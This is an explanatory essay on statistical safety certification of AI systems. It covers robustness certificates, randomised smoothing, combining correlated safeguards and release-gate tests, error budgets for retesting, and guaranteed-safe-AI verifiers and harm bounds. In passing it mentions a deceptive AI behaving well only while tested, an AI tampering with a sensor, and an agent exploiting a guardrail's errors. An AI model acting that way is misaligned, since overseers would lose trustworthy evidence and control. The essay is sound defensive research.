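If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every variant or redefining the input domain until they are. Checking every variant is easy for a single typing error, since a sentence of 50 letters has only 1,250 variants, but two errors give about 766,000 and three give 306 million. Redefining the domain, for instance by testing synonyms instead of typing errors, would undo much of the benefit of the first stage, because the authority is supposed to choose the domain according to what users do, and users will still make typing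 errors.

Chatbots add another difficulty because each free-text answer has to be judged as a failure or not, and developers often leave this to another model. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* shows that feedback from such a model can introduce dependencies that violate the assumptions behind a certificate, so a system can appear certified while breaking its safety constraints. The paper also derives conditions under which a valid certificate is still possible.

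### What the score leaves out

gRoMA ignores every picture that the network gets wrong before anyone changes it. The CIFAR10 network in its test was right about 93.7% of ordinary test pictures, so it was wrong about 6.3% of them, and none of these errors affects scores of 99.5% or more. In the braking example, a pedestrian whom the network never recognises would not lower its score. The failure bound that Bensalem and colleagues argue for would count such errors, and the AI Act's accuracy duty is about them too.

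An average failure rate can also hide poor performance on a particular group. Levy and Katz found a failure rate of 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks, and suggest stricter thresholds for the categories that matter most, such as stop signs. Even within a category, a network could miss every pedestrian in a wheelchair and still have a low average failure rate for pedestrians. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for relevant groups of people, so a certificate would need a separate bound for each group, with enough test pictures to support it.

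The certificate doesn't apply to inputs outside the chosen domain. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions, such as extreme weather, and brings the vehicle to a safe state. Safety then depends on the monitor, which needs its own failure bound. If such conditions make up 1% of driving time and the monitor misses 5% of them, the car drives without a valid certificate for one hour in 2,000.

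The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks. RoMA estimates how often random, accidental changes, such as a scratch on a lens, cause failures, while an attacker searches for a rare change that causes one. Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, so a provider would need different evidence for that part of the duty.

### Randomised smoothing

An older method does cover attacks, and it makes no assumption about how the network's scores are distributed. Other researchers had already proposed it when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved the first tight guarantee for the version with normally distributed noise. Their system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the label that the network chooses most often. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the original picture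 can alter the result. The guaranteed radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. A share p of the area under a bell curve lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the zero-failure formula gives p = 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ.

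The bell curve is not a problem here because it describes noise that the system itself adds. The only probability comes from the checker's random choices, as in the Miller–Rabin primality test. The tester can make the error rate as small as desired by running more copies.

However, the guarantee covers only one picture, and a stable label may still be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the system that takes the vote, which must run the network many times for each picture. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of test pictures against changes of total size 0.5, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

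A developer could combine this method with ordinary sampling. If a system gives a correct, guaranteed label to each of 299 randomly chosen pictures, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail to do so on fewer than 1% of pictures. The guarantees may be wrong, but if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, the total chance of error rises only from 5% to 5.3%, by the union bound. The resulting bound on the failure rate would cover small deliberate changes to the pictures, although few current networks would pass such a test.

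For text, the system can replace words at random instead of adding noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculated such guarantees for several defences of language models in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. On average, one defence is guaranteed to withstand any attack that changes up to about two tokens (words or parts of words), or that adds up to about six to the end of a prompt. One well-known attack adds 20, so these guarantees are still too small to rule out realistic attacks.

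### Who should choose the number

Levy and Perl want regulators to choose acceptable failure rates after public deliberation, and international standards bodies to turn those rates into technical requirements. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. No major jurisdiction has yet made this choice for AI.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that uniform thresholds can work, because high-risk systems and their errors differ so much. They also note that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments. These are good objections to a single threshold for all high-risk AI, but they are weaker against a threshold for one narrow use, such as the share of melanomas that software may miss when it decides which patients see a dermatologist. An authority could set that threshold by comparison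 with current practice, add a limit on false alarms, and require the software to meet both for each major skin type.

Until an authority does this, the provider chooses. Levy and Perl argue that a RoMA certificate would supply evidence that the Act requires but does not describe. A provider could include one in its documentation, but under the Act a system is presumed to meet the requirements only if it complies with a published harmonised standard, and no such standard exists yet for accuracy.

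### Who pays for a certified failure

A certificate with a failure bound above zero can be true even if the system harms some people. Suppose an authority lets melanoma software miss up to 5% of cancers, and doctors use it on 1,000 people who have melanoma. Up to 50 missed cancers would be consistent with the certificate, and none of those patients could show from their own case alone that the certificate was false.

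Levy and Perl state that setting an acceptable failure rate has direct implications for civil liability. They suggest that courts might come to use a certified failure rate as a benchmark, but leave the details to others. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A failure rate that a public authority had openly accepted could influence a court's view of what people are entitled to expect, but it would not automatically settle the case.

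Treating a certificate as a complete defence would leave the 50 patients uncompensated for a risk that the authority accepted on everyone's behalf. It would also give the provider little reason to reduce the miss rate below 5%. Under a fairer rule, a valid certificate would protect the provider from fines and accusations of carelessness, but the provider or its insurer would still compensate the patients. At €200,000 per missed cancer, compensation would cost at most about €10,000 per melanoma patient examined, which the provider could weigh against the cost of improving the software.

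That protection should depend on the provider having tested honestly. If it chose easy pictures or concealed earlier failed tests, the certificate should be no defence. The case is harder if the provider followed the rules but the authority defined the input domain badly, for example by leaving out pictures from cheap phones that many patients use. Levy and Perl's two stages would at least leave a public record of who made that decision.

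## Releasing a model after many imperfect tests

Developers rarely rely on a single test before releasing an AI model. They may run dozens of tests for different flaws and add filters and monitors. The combined protection from these checks depends on whether one failure is enough to cause harm or all of them must fail first, and on how often they fail on the same cases.

### One failure or all of them

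If harm follows whenever any part fails, the union bound limits the total risk. For parts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds however the failures are related. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply it to a care-home robot controlled by a language model. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules. Another checks that the robot is in a situation it is approved for, and a third keeps its movements safe. In their illustration, the layers hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. All three have to hold because each guards against a different danger.

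The failure probabilities add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the robot is safe with a probability of at least 0.77. If the layers failed independently, the probability would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.79. In either case, it can't exceed 0.90, the reliability of the weakest layer, so strengthening the other layers can't fully make up for a weak one. If the second layer's reliability dropped to 0.75, the guarantee would fall to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.73.

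Certificates combine in the same way, except that both the failure bounds and the chances that those bounds are wrong add up. Suppose a developer has ten certificates for ten kinds of failure, each with a bound of 0.1% at 99% confidence. Together they show, at 90% confidence, that the chance of at least one of these failures is below 1%.

The calculation changes if each layer could prevent the harm alone, as in defence in depth. Harm then requires every layer to fail, and the limits come from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

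max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The robot's failure probabilities give very different ranges under the two arrangements:

| Arrangement | Lowest possible risk | Risk if independent | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if any layer fails | 10% | 21% | 23% |
| Harm only if all three fail | 0% | 0.04% | 5% |

Wrongly assuming that the safeguards fail independently makes little difference in the top row, but in the bottom row it could understate the risk by a factor of 125. An operator who doesn't know how the safeguards' failures are related can assume only that together they are at least as reliable as the best one.

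Under Srivastava's R-BED framework, if two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time, the operator should assume that both may fail together up to 10% of the time, not the 2% expected if failures were independent. To claim a lower figure, the operator needs evidence of independence, such as a test with both safeguards degraded.

### Why a shared cause can help or hurt

A shared cause concentrates failures in fewer cases without changing their average total, as long as each part keeps its own failure rate. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example based on AI agents that classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. If each step fails on 5% of cases, 1,000 cases contain 100 failures on average. If the steps fail independently, about 98 cases contain a failure, and both steps fail in two or three of them. If their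 failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average in Li's experiments, about 83 cases contain a failure, and both steps fail in about 17 of them.

Compared with a system whose steps fail independently, a system that needs both steps to be right therefore goes wrong about 15% less often, while one that needs only one of them to be right goes wrong nearly seven times as often.

With three or more parts, correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the risk. Li describes three parts that each fail half the time, with every pair failing together 27% of the time. All three could then fail together 4% of the time, which makes the chance of at least one failure 73%, or 27% of the time, which makes it 96%. An operator with three safeguards therefore has to count how often all three fail at once.

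If any single failure causes harm, measured overlaps can still improve the union bound. Li proves that the operator may subtract the overlaps of a set of pairs that links all the parts without forming a loop. For three parts, that means two pairs. If every pair of the robot's layers failed together 2% of the time, the bound on the risk would fall from 23% to 19%. Subtracting all three overlaps could make the result lower than the true risk, because cases in which all three layers fail would be added three times and subtracted three times, leaving them out. If all three failed together 0.4% of the time, the true risk would be 17.4%, but the calculation would give 17%.

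### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to make software failures independent by having several people write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 test of this idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

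Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases. They counted a failure if any of a version's 241 outputs differed from a reference program's, or if the version crashed. The reference program had already run on several million cases in an earlier study.

Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of cases right. But two or more versions failed together on far more cases than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Suppose every version had failed independently on 1% of cases, which is a higher failure rate than any of them had. The chance of eight failing together even once in a million cases would then have been only about 1 in 5,000.

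Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were very similar. Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, and the experiment covered a single problem, so professional teams might see a smaller effect. The result still shows that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent.

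In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-case test. In the main run of a million cases, two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

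Voting still cut failures to about a third. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one case in a million, since 3 × 0.000387² is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have expected voting to cut failures by a factor of more than 800.

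Checks on AI systems can also have a common origin. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of AI agents that handle phone customers' problems. The benchmark's scoring marked 231 runs as failures. A monitor that looks for early signs of failure flagged 161 of those 231, when 93 would be expected if the monitor and the scoring were independent. The monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels and could easily repeat their mistakes, so this overlap is weaker confirmation than it appears.

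Checking whether the agents had followed the company's rules was more useful, because it flagged 160 runs that the benchmark had passed. After the rule check and one other check, the monitor flagged only six more runs. A check that looks for a different kind of problem can therefore add much more than another check trained on the same labels.

Using a different AI model for each check may not help much. Li found about the same dependence between pairs of steps whether they used the same model or different ones. The dependence seemed to come from cases that were hard for every model. The comparison covered six fairly small models and two sets of network data, so the result may not hold for other kinds of checks.

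### How many tests a model should have to pass

A release gate is a rule for deciding whether a developer may deploy a model, given its results on a set of tests. Many developers require a model to pass every test. A bad model then passes the gate only if every test misses its flaw, but a single false alarm rejects a good model. If the tests tend to err on the same models, the gate passes more bad models but also rejects fewer good ones.

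*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how strict such a gate should be. In the main example, a developer has 1,000 bad candidates and 10 good ones, such as versions of a model saved at different points in training. Each test passes a bad candidate 30% of the time (the miss rate) and fails a good one 5% of the time (the false-alarm rate). The developer wants 99% of released models to be good.

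If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.17. The odds start at 1 to 100 and have to reach 99 to 1, so the number of tests, k, must satisfy

(0.95/0.3)ᵏ ≥ 9,900

Eight tests are enough. On average they let through 0.07 of the 1,000 bad candidates and keep 6.6 of the 10 good ones.

To represent tests that err together, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden trait, θ, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a bad candidate, θ represents how well its flaw hides from the tests. For a good one, it represents how clearly the tests recognise its quality. A candidate's score on each test is

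√ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × noise

The noise is different for every test and follows the same bell curve. The candidate passes if its score is above a threshold, which differs for good and bad candidates so that the miss rate stays at 30% and the false-alarm rate at 5%. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a candidate's scores on any two tests. It has a huge effect on the number of tests that a pass-all gate needs:

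| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The number rises fast because the first few tests remove the candidates with obvious flaws and leave the ones whose flaws are well hidden. At a correlation of 0.5, a bad candidate with an average θ passes each test 23% of the time and has almost no chance of passing all eight. But a bad candidate whose θ is two standard deviations above average passes each test 90% of the time, and passes all eight about 40% of the time. About 23 of the 1,000 bad candidates have a θ at least this high, more than twice the number of good candidates.

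The thousands of tests needed to remove the bad candidates also remove most of the good ones. At this correlation, a good candidate with an average θ fails 1% of tests, or about 52 of 5,182. Only the candidates whose quality the tests detect most easily pass them all.

Allowing some failed tests avoids this loss if the tests are nearly independent. With 20 independent tests, a gate that requires 15 passes meets the 99% target and keeps almost every good candidate. At a correlation of 0.1 between tests, a gate that requires 34 passes out of 40 keeps 97% of them. At 0.3, no gate with up to 40 tests meets the target. With 80 tests, only a gate that requires passing all of them meets it, and that gate keeps 28% of the good candidates.

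Pollanen proves that, for a fixed set of tests in this mathematical model, a stricter gate always raises the share of released models that are good. A developer who looked only at that share would therefore choose the pass-all gate, however many good models it rejected. Pollanen instead recommends the most lenient gate that meets the target. If no gate meets it, the developer should say so rather than treat the strictest gate as good enough.

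This flexibility makes sense only if all the tests measure the same requirement. Passing accuracy tests shouldn't make up for helping users build weapons. Each mandatory requirement needs its own gate, and the model has to pass all of them.

### When the developer misjudges the correlation

In a second example, a developer has 500 candidates, of which 10 are good, and 12 tests with the same error rates as before. If the tests were independent, a pass-all gate would release only 0.0003 bad models on average. The developer knows the tests overlap somewhat and assumes a correlation of 0.2. The gate would then release an average of 0.4 bad models and 6.2 good ones. About 94% of released models would be good, so even the strictest gate misses the 99% target.

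If the correlation is really 0.4, the same gate releases 4.3 bad models and 6.9 good ones on average, so only 62% of released models are good. The number of good models rises slightly because false alarms also coincide more often. Misjudging the correlation matters more than the choice between neighbouring gates. At the assumed correlation, lowering the requirement from 12 passes to 11 would reduce the share of good models only to 79%. For 99% of released models to be good under a gate that requires passing every test, the developer would need 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 but 216 at 0.4.

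The developer can't use a public leaderboard to estimate how correlated the tests' errors are. Models differ in overall quality, so their scores on different tests rise and fall together even if the errors are unrelated. Pollanen notes that the developer needs candidates already known to be good or bad, and has to measure the correlation separately within each group. The developer could create known bad candidates by training models with deliberate flaws, but real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

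### What the release-gate model assumes

These figures are calculated, not measured from real tests. The calculations assume that every test has the same error rates, that every pair of tests is equally correlated, and that this correlation is the same for good and bad candidates. In practice, two tests that use the same data may be highly correlated while a third is nearly independent of both. If the correlation differs between good and bad candidates, a stricter gate may lower the share of released models that are good.

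The bell-curve assumption matters most when tests are highly correlated. The 5,182-test gate lets through about one bad candidate in 100,000, so the result depends on how many flaws are more than four standard deviations better hidden than average, a number no developer could realistically measure. The 5,182 figure is best read as a warning that adding similar tests can become useless, not as a forecast of how many tests to run.

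The task is also unusually hard because there are 100 bad candidates for each good one. If only one candidate in five were bad, three independent tests would be enough. The 99% applies to a candidate chosen at random before testing. If the developer releases only the top scorer among those that pass, the chance that it is good may be different.

Dependence between tests can also be informative. In one of Pollanen's examples, good candidates always pass both tests or fail both, while bad candidates pass exactly one. Neither result alone helps distinguish good candidates from bad ones, but comparing the two results identifies every bad candidate.

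A developer can avoid relying on the bell curve by running the whole gate on candidates already known to be good or bad. Suppose it wants 95% confidence and wants to be free to choose among 20 gates afterwards. It must estimate two rates for each gate, so it allows each of the 40 estimates a 0.125% chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that any estimate is wrong is at most 5%.

This takes a lot of data. Pollanen calculates that the gate would have to reject about 221,000 known-bad candidates without passing any, assuming 100 bad candidates per good one, a 99% target and a gate shown to keep at least 30% of good candidates. If one candidate in five were bad, the same formula would require about 550. Even 550 is a lot of models, because versions from the same training run resemble each other and don't automatically count as independent.

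Finding less similar tests may take less work. In the main example, lowering the correlation between tests from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the number of tests needed from 74 to 13 and nearly doubles the share of good candidates that pass the gate.

### Trying again until the model passes

If a model fails, its developer will usually change it and test it again. Suppose the model remains bad and has a chance b of passing each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of k attempts is

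1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

With b at 5%, this is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty. Repeated test campaigns for reactor software have the same problem.

The attempts may not be independent. An unchanged model will mostly give the same answers to the same prompts, so testing it again adds little to its chance of passing. Even when attempts are dependent, the union bound limits the chance of a false pass in k attempts to k × b, but only if the chance per attempt, b, stays the same. A developer who sees the failed prompts can train the model on them without removing the underlying flaw. If the chance of a false pass then rises from 5% on the first attempt to 10%, 15% and 20% on the next three, the model has a 42% chance of passing within four attempts, compared with 19% if the chance stays at 5%.

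An error budget can prevent this accumulation. Before the first attempt, the assessor fixes the total chance of a false pass, say 5%, and divides it among the attempts. By the union bound, the total stays within 5% as long as the shares add up to no more than that. The assessor doesn't even need to know the number of attempts in advance, because each one can use half of what remains. For a failure bound of 1%, the zero-failure formula then gives:

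| Attempt | Share of the budget | Tests required, all without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 505 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 574 |

A developer who had only one attempt could use the whole 5% on it and would need 299 tests. Each attempt after the first takes about 69 more tests than the one before, which is a modest increase for the protection. Good systems are also somewhat more likely to fail the longer tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 3% chance of failing a 299-test attempt and a 6% chance of failing the fourth attempt in the table.

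*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies an error budget to AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory and tools. Such agents can produce new candidates indefinitely. Lonkar requires the developer to freeze each candidate before drawing its test sample, and to fix the measures and required margins before seeing any results. If the developer uses the results to improve the candidate, the new version needs a fresh sample. Drug researchers use a related method, alpha-spending, to check a trial's results several times before it ends. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in a simplified simulation without a real agent.

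The scheme also deals with gradual decline by comparing a candidate's most important abilities with those of a fixed reference version, instead of with the version it would replace. Otherwise, ten updates could each make the agent one percentage point worse at refusing dangerous requests, and each could pass because the loss was small. To change the reference version, the developer has to test the new one against the old and keep track of the total loss.

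Someone other than the developer should keep the count of attempts, because a developer could leave out failed attempts or get a new budget by renaming the model. The regulator also has to decide how many developers one budget covers. If 100 developers each have a budget of 5% and submit only unsafe models, on average up to five of them will get an unsafe model approved.

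## Guaranteed safe AI: approving actions by a bound on harm

The tests in the previous section end when the developer releases the model, but an operator can keep checking a system while it runs and block any action whose chance of causing harm is too high. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of designs that would give such checks a mathematical basis. Each design has a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier.

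An AI system that chooses insulin doses for hospital patients could use a world model to predict how a dose will change a patient's blood sugar. The safety specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in the next six hours stay below one in a million. The pump would give a proposed dose only if the verifier showed that the dose meets this requirement according to the world model.

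Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a driverless car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but by the zero-failure formula, the confidence in that claim is only 63%. The car's safety record could also stop applying if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

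### Verifier levels from 0 to 10

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, which lets people compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Searches for failures automatically, choosing new inputs in response to the system's outputs |
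| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to guide the search |
| 6 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines this eventual coverage with a search that starts where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that the true value can't exceed |
| 10 | Gives such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

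Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 7 search would eventually find every failure, but an operator has to stop it at some point and then has no figure to compare with an acceptance threshold. Level 8 provides a figure, but knowing that 0.1% of inputs remain unchecked doesn't limit the failure probability unless the operator also knows how often those inputs occur in use. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs. People don't need to understand such a proof if they trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

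At level 9 the bound can be zero, but it holds only relative to the world model. Kidney disease slows the removal of insulin from the body, so if the insulin model ignores the disease, a proof that no dose is dangerous doesn't cover patients who have it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such model errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this minimum probability is 99.9% for 1,000 doses but only 37% for a million.

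World models therefore have their own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited all of it, and at level 4, it comes with a proof that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. A level 10 proof about a level 1 model would leave most of the doubt unresolved.

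The specification must also state how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation should ideally determine this. Society could, for example, set a limit on how often harm of each size may occur per year, and regulators could challenge the assumptions behind a developer's claim to meet it. The proposal includes no numbers for these limits.

### Weighing rival theories

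Several theories about how patients respond to insulin may fit the same data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the probability of harm that doesn't require knowing which theory is true.

They start from a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates could understate the danger if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest estimate can't understate it, but a single absurd theory could then block every action. The method therefore takes the highest estimate only among theories that are still plausible:

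1. Give each theory a starting weight and update the weights on the data by Bayes' rule.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes its own weight and those of all theories ranked above it.
4. Use the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts.

Suppose there are four theories about an insulin dose:

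| Theory | Weight after the data | Weight as a share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 50% |

With α at 0.05, the method drops theory D and the bound is 4%. With α at 0.01, it keeps all four theories and the bound is 50%. The weighted average of the predictions is 1.5%.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all actions at all times, if

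α < δ × P(true theory)

where P is the true theory's starting weight. If the four theories started with equal weights of 25%, setting α to 0.01 gives 96% confidence and setting it to 0.05 gives 80%. Above 0.25 there is no guarantee at all.

The proof works because data rarely count heavily against the theory that produced them. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. While the weight stays above that level, it is more than α times any running total, so the method keeps the true theory.

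This result needs fewer assumptions than most sampling arguments. The data don't have to be independent, so they can come from a system that learns as it acts. But the true theory has to be on the list, with a starting weight above zero, and the list has to be finite or countable. The confidence level also depends on that starting weight, which nobody knows. An operator who thinks it could be as low as one in a million needs α below 10⁻⁸ for 99% confidence. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data that doesn't depend on this weight, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number required.

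The data must also record harm correctly. If an AI system tampers with a blood sugar sensor, the data will favour a theory that predicts what the sensor records over one that predicts what happens to the patient. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the method will very probably keep both theories as long as the recording works. If tampering is a harm under the correct theory, the system could then avoid even the first instance of tampering.

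### What caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested their bound in a simulated game. An agent picks one of ten actions, up to 25 times. Each action has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. If a reward is too high, the game ends in an explosion, which imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold.

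Across 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average of all the theories. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal starting weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. The intermediate values were probably well above that, so the agent earned its rewards mostly without the guarantee.

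Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and they haven't established a limit on how much this would hamper the system. They suggest a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Blocking an action can also do harm. A pump that withholds every dose endangers patients, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as calling a nurse. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want a trustworthy backup system that can take over when observations contradict the world model.

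A practical system would also have to approximate the weights, probably with a neural network, because exact calculation is rarely feasible. The agent proposing the actions might then learn to exploit the network's errors, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

### A budget for a million actions

In the game, even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so the threshold for each action has to be derived from a limit on the total risk.

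Suppose a system takes a million actions a year, and society tolerates a 1% chance that it causes a certain kind of harm in that year. By the union bound, it is enough to keep the probability of harm for each action at or below

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

Assuming that the actions fail independently would raise this limit only to 1.005 × 10⁻⁸.

Ordinary testing can't establish that an action's probability of harm is no more than 10⁻⁸. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300 million representative actions, or 300 years of operation, without harm. An estimate that averages the predictions of weighted theories has to weight even very improbable theories accurately. A theory with a weight of one in a million that predicts a 1% chance of harm adds 10⁻⁸ to the average, which is the whole limit for the action. Few experts could say whether such a theory deserves a weight of one in a million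 or one in 100,000.

With the bound from Bengio and colleagues, the operator counts δ only once, because the guarantee covers all actions together. The chance of harm over the year is at most δ plus the sum of the limits for the actions. The operator could set δ to 0.5% and divide the other 0.5% among the actions, at 5 × 10⁻⁹ each. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a million, α would also have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The verifier would have to find every theory with at least that share of the running total and check that none predicts a chance of harm above 5 × 10⁻⁹.

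Longer use or more copies make the limit stricter if the same 1% has to cover everything:

| Use | Actions | Limit per action |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a year | 1 million | 10⁻⁸ |
| One copy for ten years | 10 million | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 copies for a year | 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 copies for ten years | 10 billion | 10⁻¹² |

A regulator could instead allow a 1% risk for each year or each copy, but the total risk would then grow with the number of years or copies. A 1% risk every year gives a 63% chance of harm within a century if the years are independent. With 1,000 independent copies at 1% each, harm within the year is almost certain. If all the copies share one fault, the chance of any harm could stay near 1%, but all the copies might cause harm at once.

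The budget is much easier to meet if most actions can't cause the harm in question. If access controls leave only 1,000 dangerous actions a year, each can have a risk of up to 10⁻⁵. The operator can also subtract each approved action's bound from the 1% and stop the system when nothing is left. A valuable but risky action could then use as much of the budget as thousands of routine ones. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) also propose tracking a risk budget during operation, but they divide it among a system's data, hardware and models. They acknowledge that this division is approximate because the components interact.

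### Releasing answers without review

A limit of 10⁻⁸ is unnecessary for mistakes that people can correct later. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, November 2026) proposed a method for deciding which AI answers an organisation can release without human review. One AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises the answer, up to a set number of times. If no version reaches the required score, a human expert takes over.

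The organisation has to choose a release rule, which combines a required score with a number of rounds. It first sets a limit on the error rate among released answers and a second limit on the chance of choosing a rule that breaks the first. Experts then judge a sample of the answers that the candidate rules would release. The organisation approves a rule if the experts find so few errors in its answers that its true error rate is very unlikely to be at or above the first limit, after a correction for comparing many rules. It then uses the approved rule that appears to release the most answers. If it approves none, experts handle everything.

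Cho and Sun tested 30 candidate rules on questions about financial reports, with limits of 5% on the error rate and 10% on the chance of a bad choice. Over 30 repetitions, the method released an average of 2.5% of answers after 1,000 expert judgments and 24.2% after 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The share rose because the method approved the same strict rule, which requires a perfect score within ten rounds, in 29 of the 30 repetitions instead of 3. By the method's formula, approval would be guaranteed if experts judged 88 of the rule's answers and found no errors, but most of the expert judgments went to answers that met only the looser rules.

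Relying on the AI scores alone worked badly. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 led to error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%. Requiring consecutive perfect scores kept errors below the limit but released at most 1.3% of answers.

A rule whose error rate is below the limit may still lack the evidence for approval. On a set of harder questions, the strict rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, yet the method never approved it at the 5% limit with 800 expert judgments. With a 10% limit, the method approved it in 22 of 30 repetitions. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit. In one simulation, it rose from 600 for a gap of five percentage points to 16,300 for a gap of one point.

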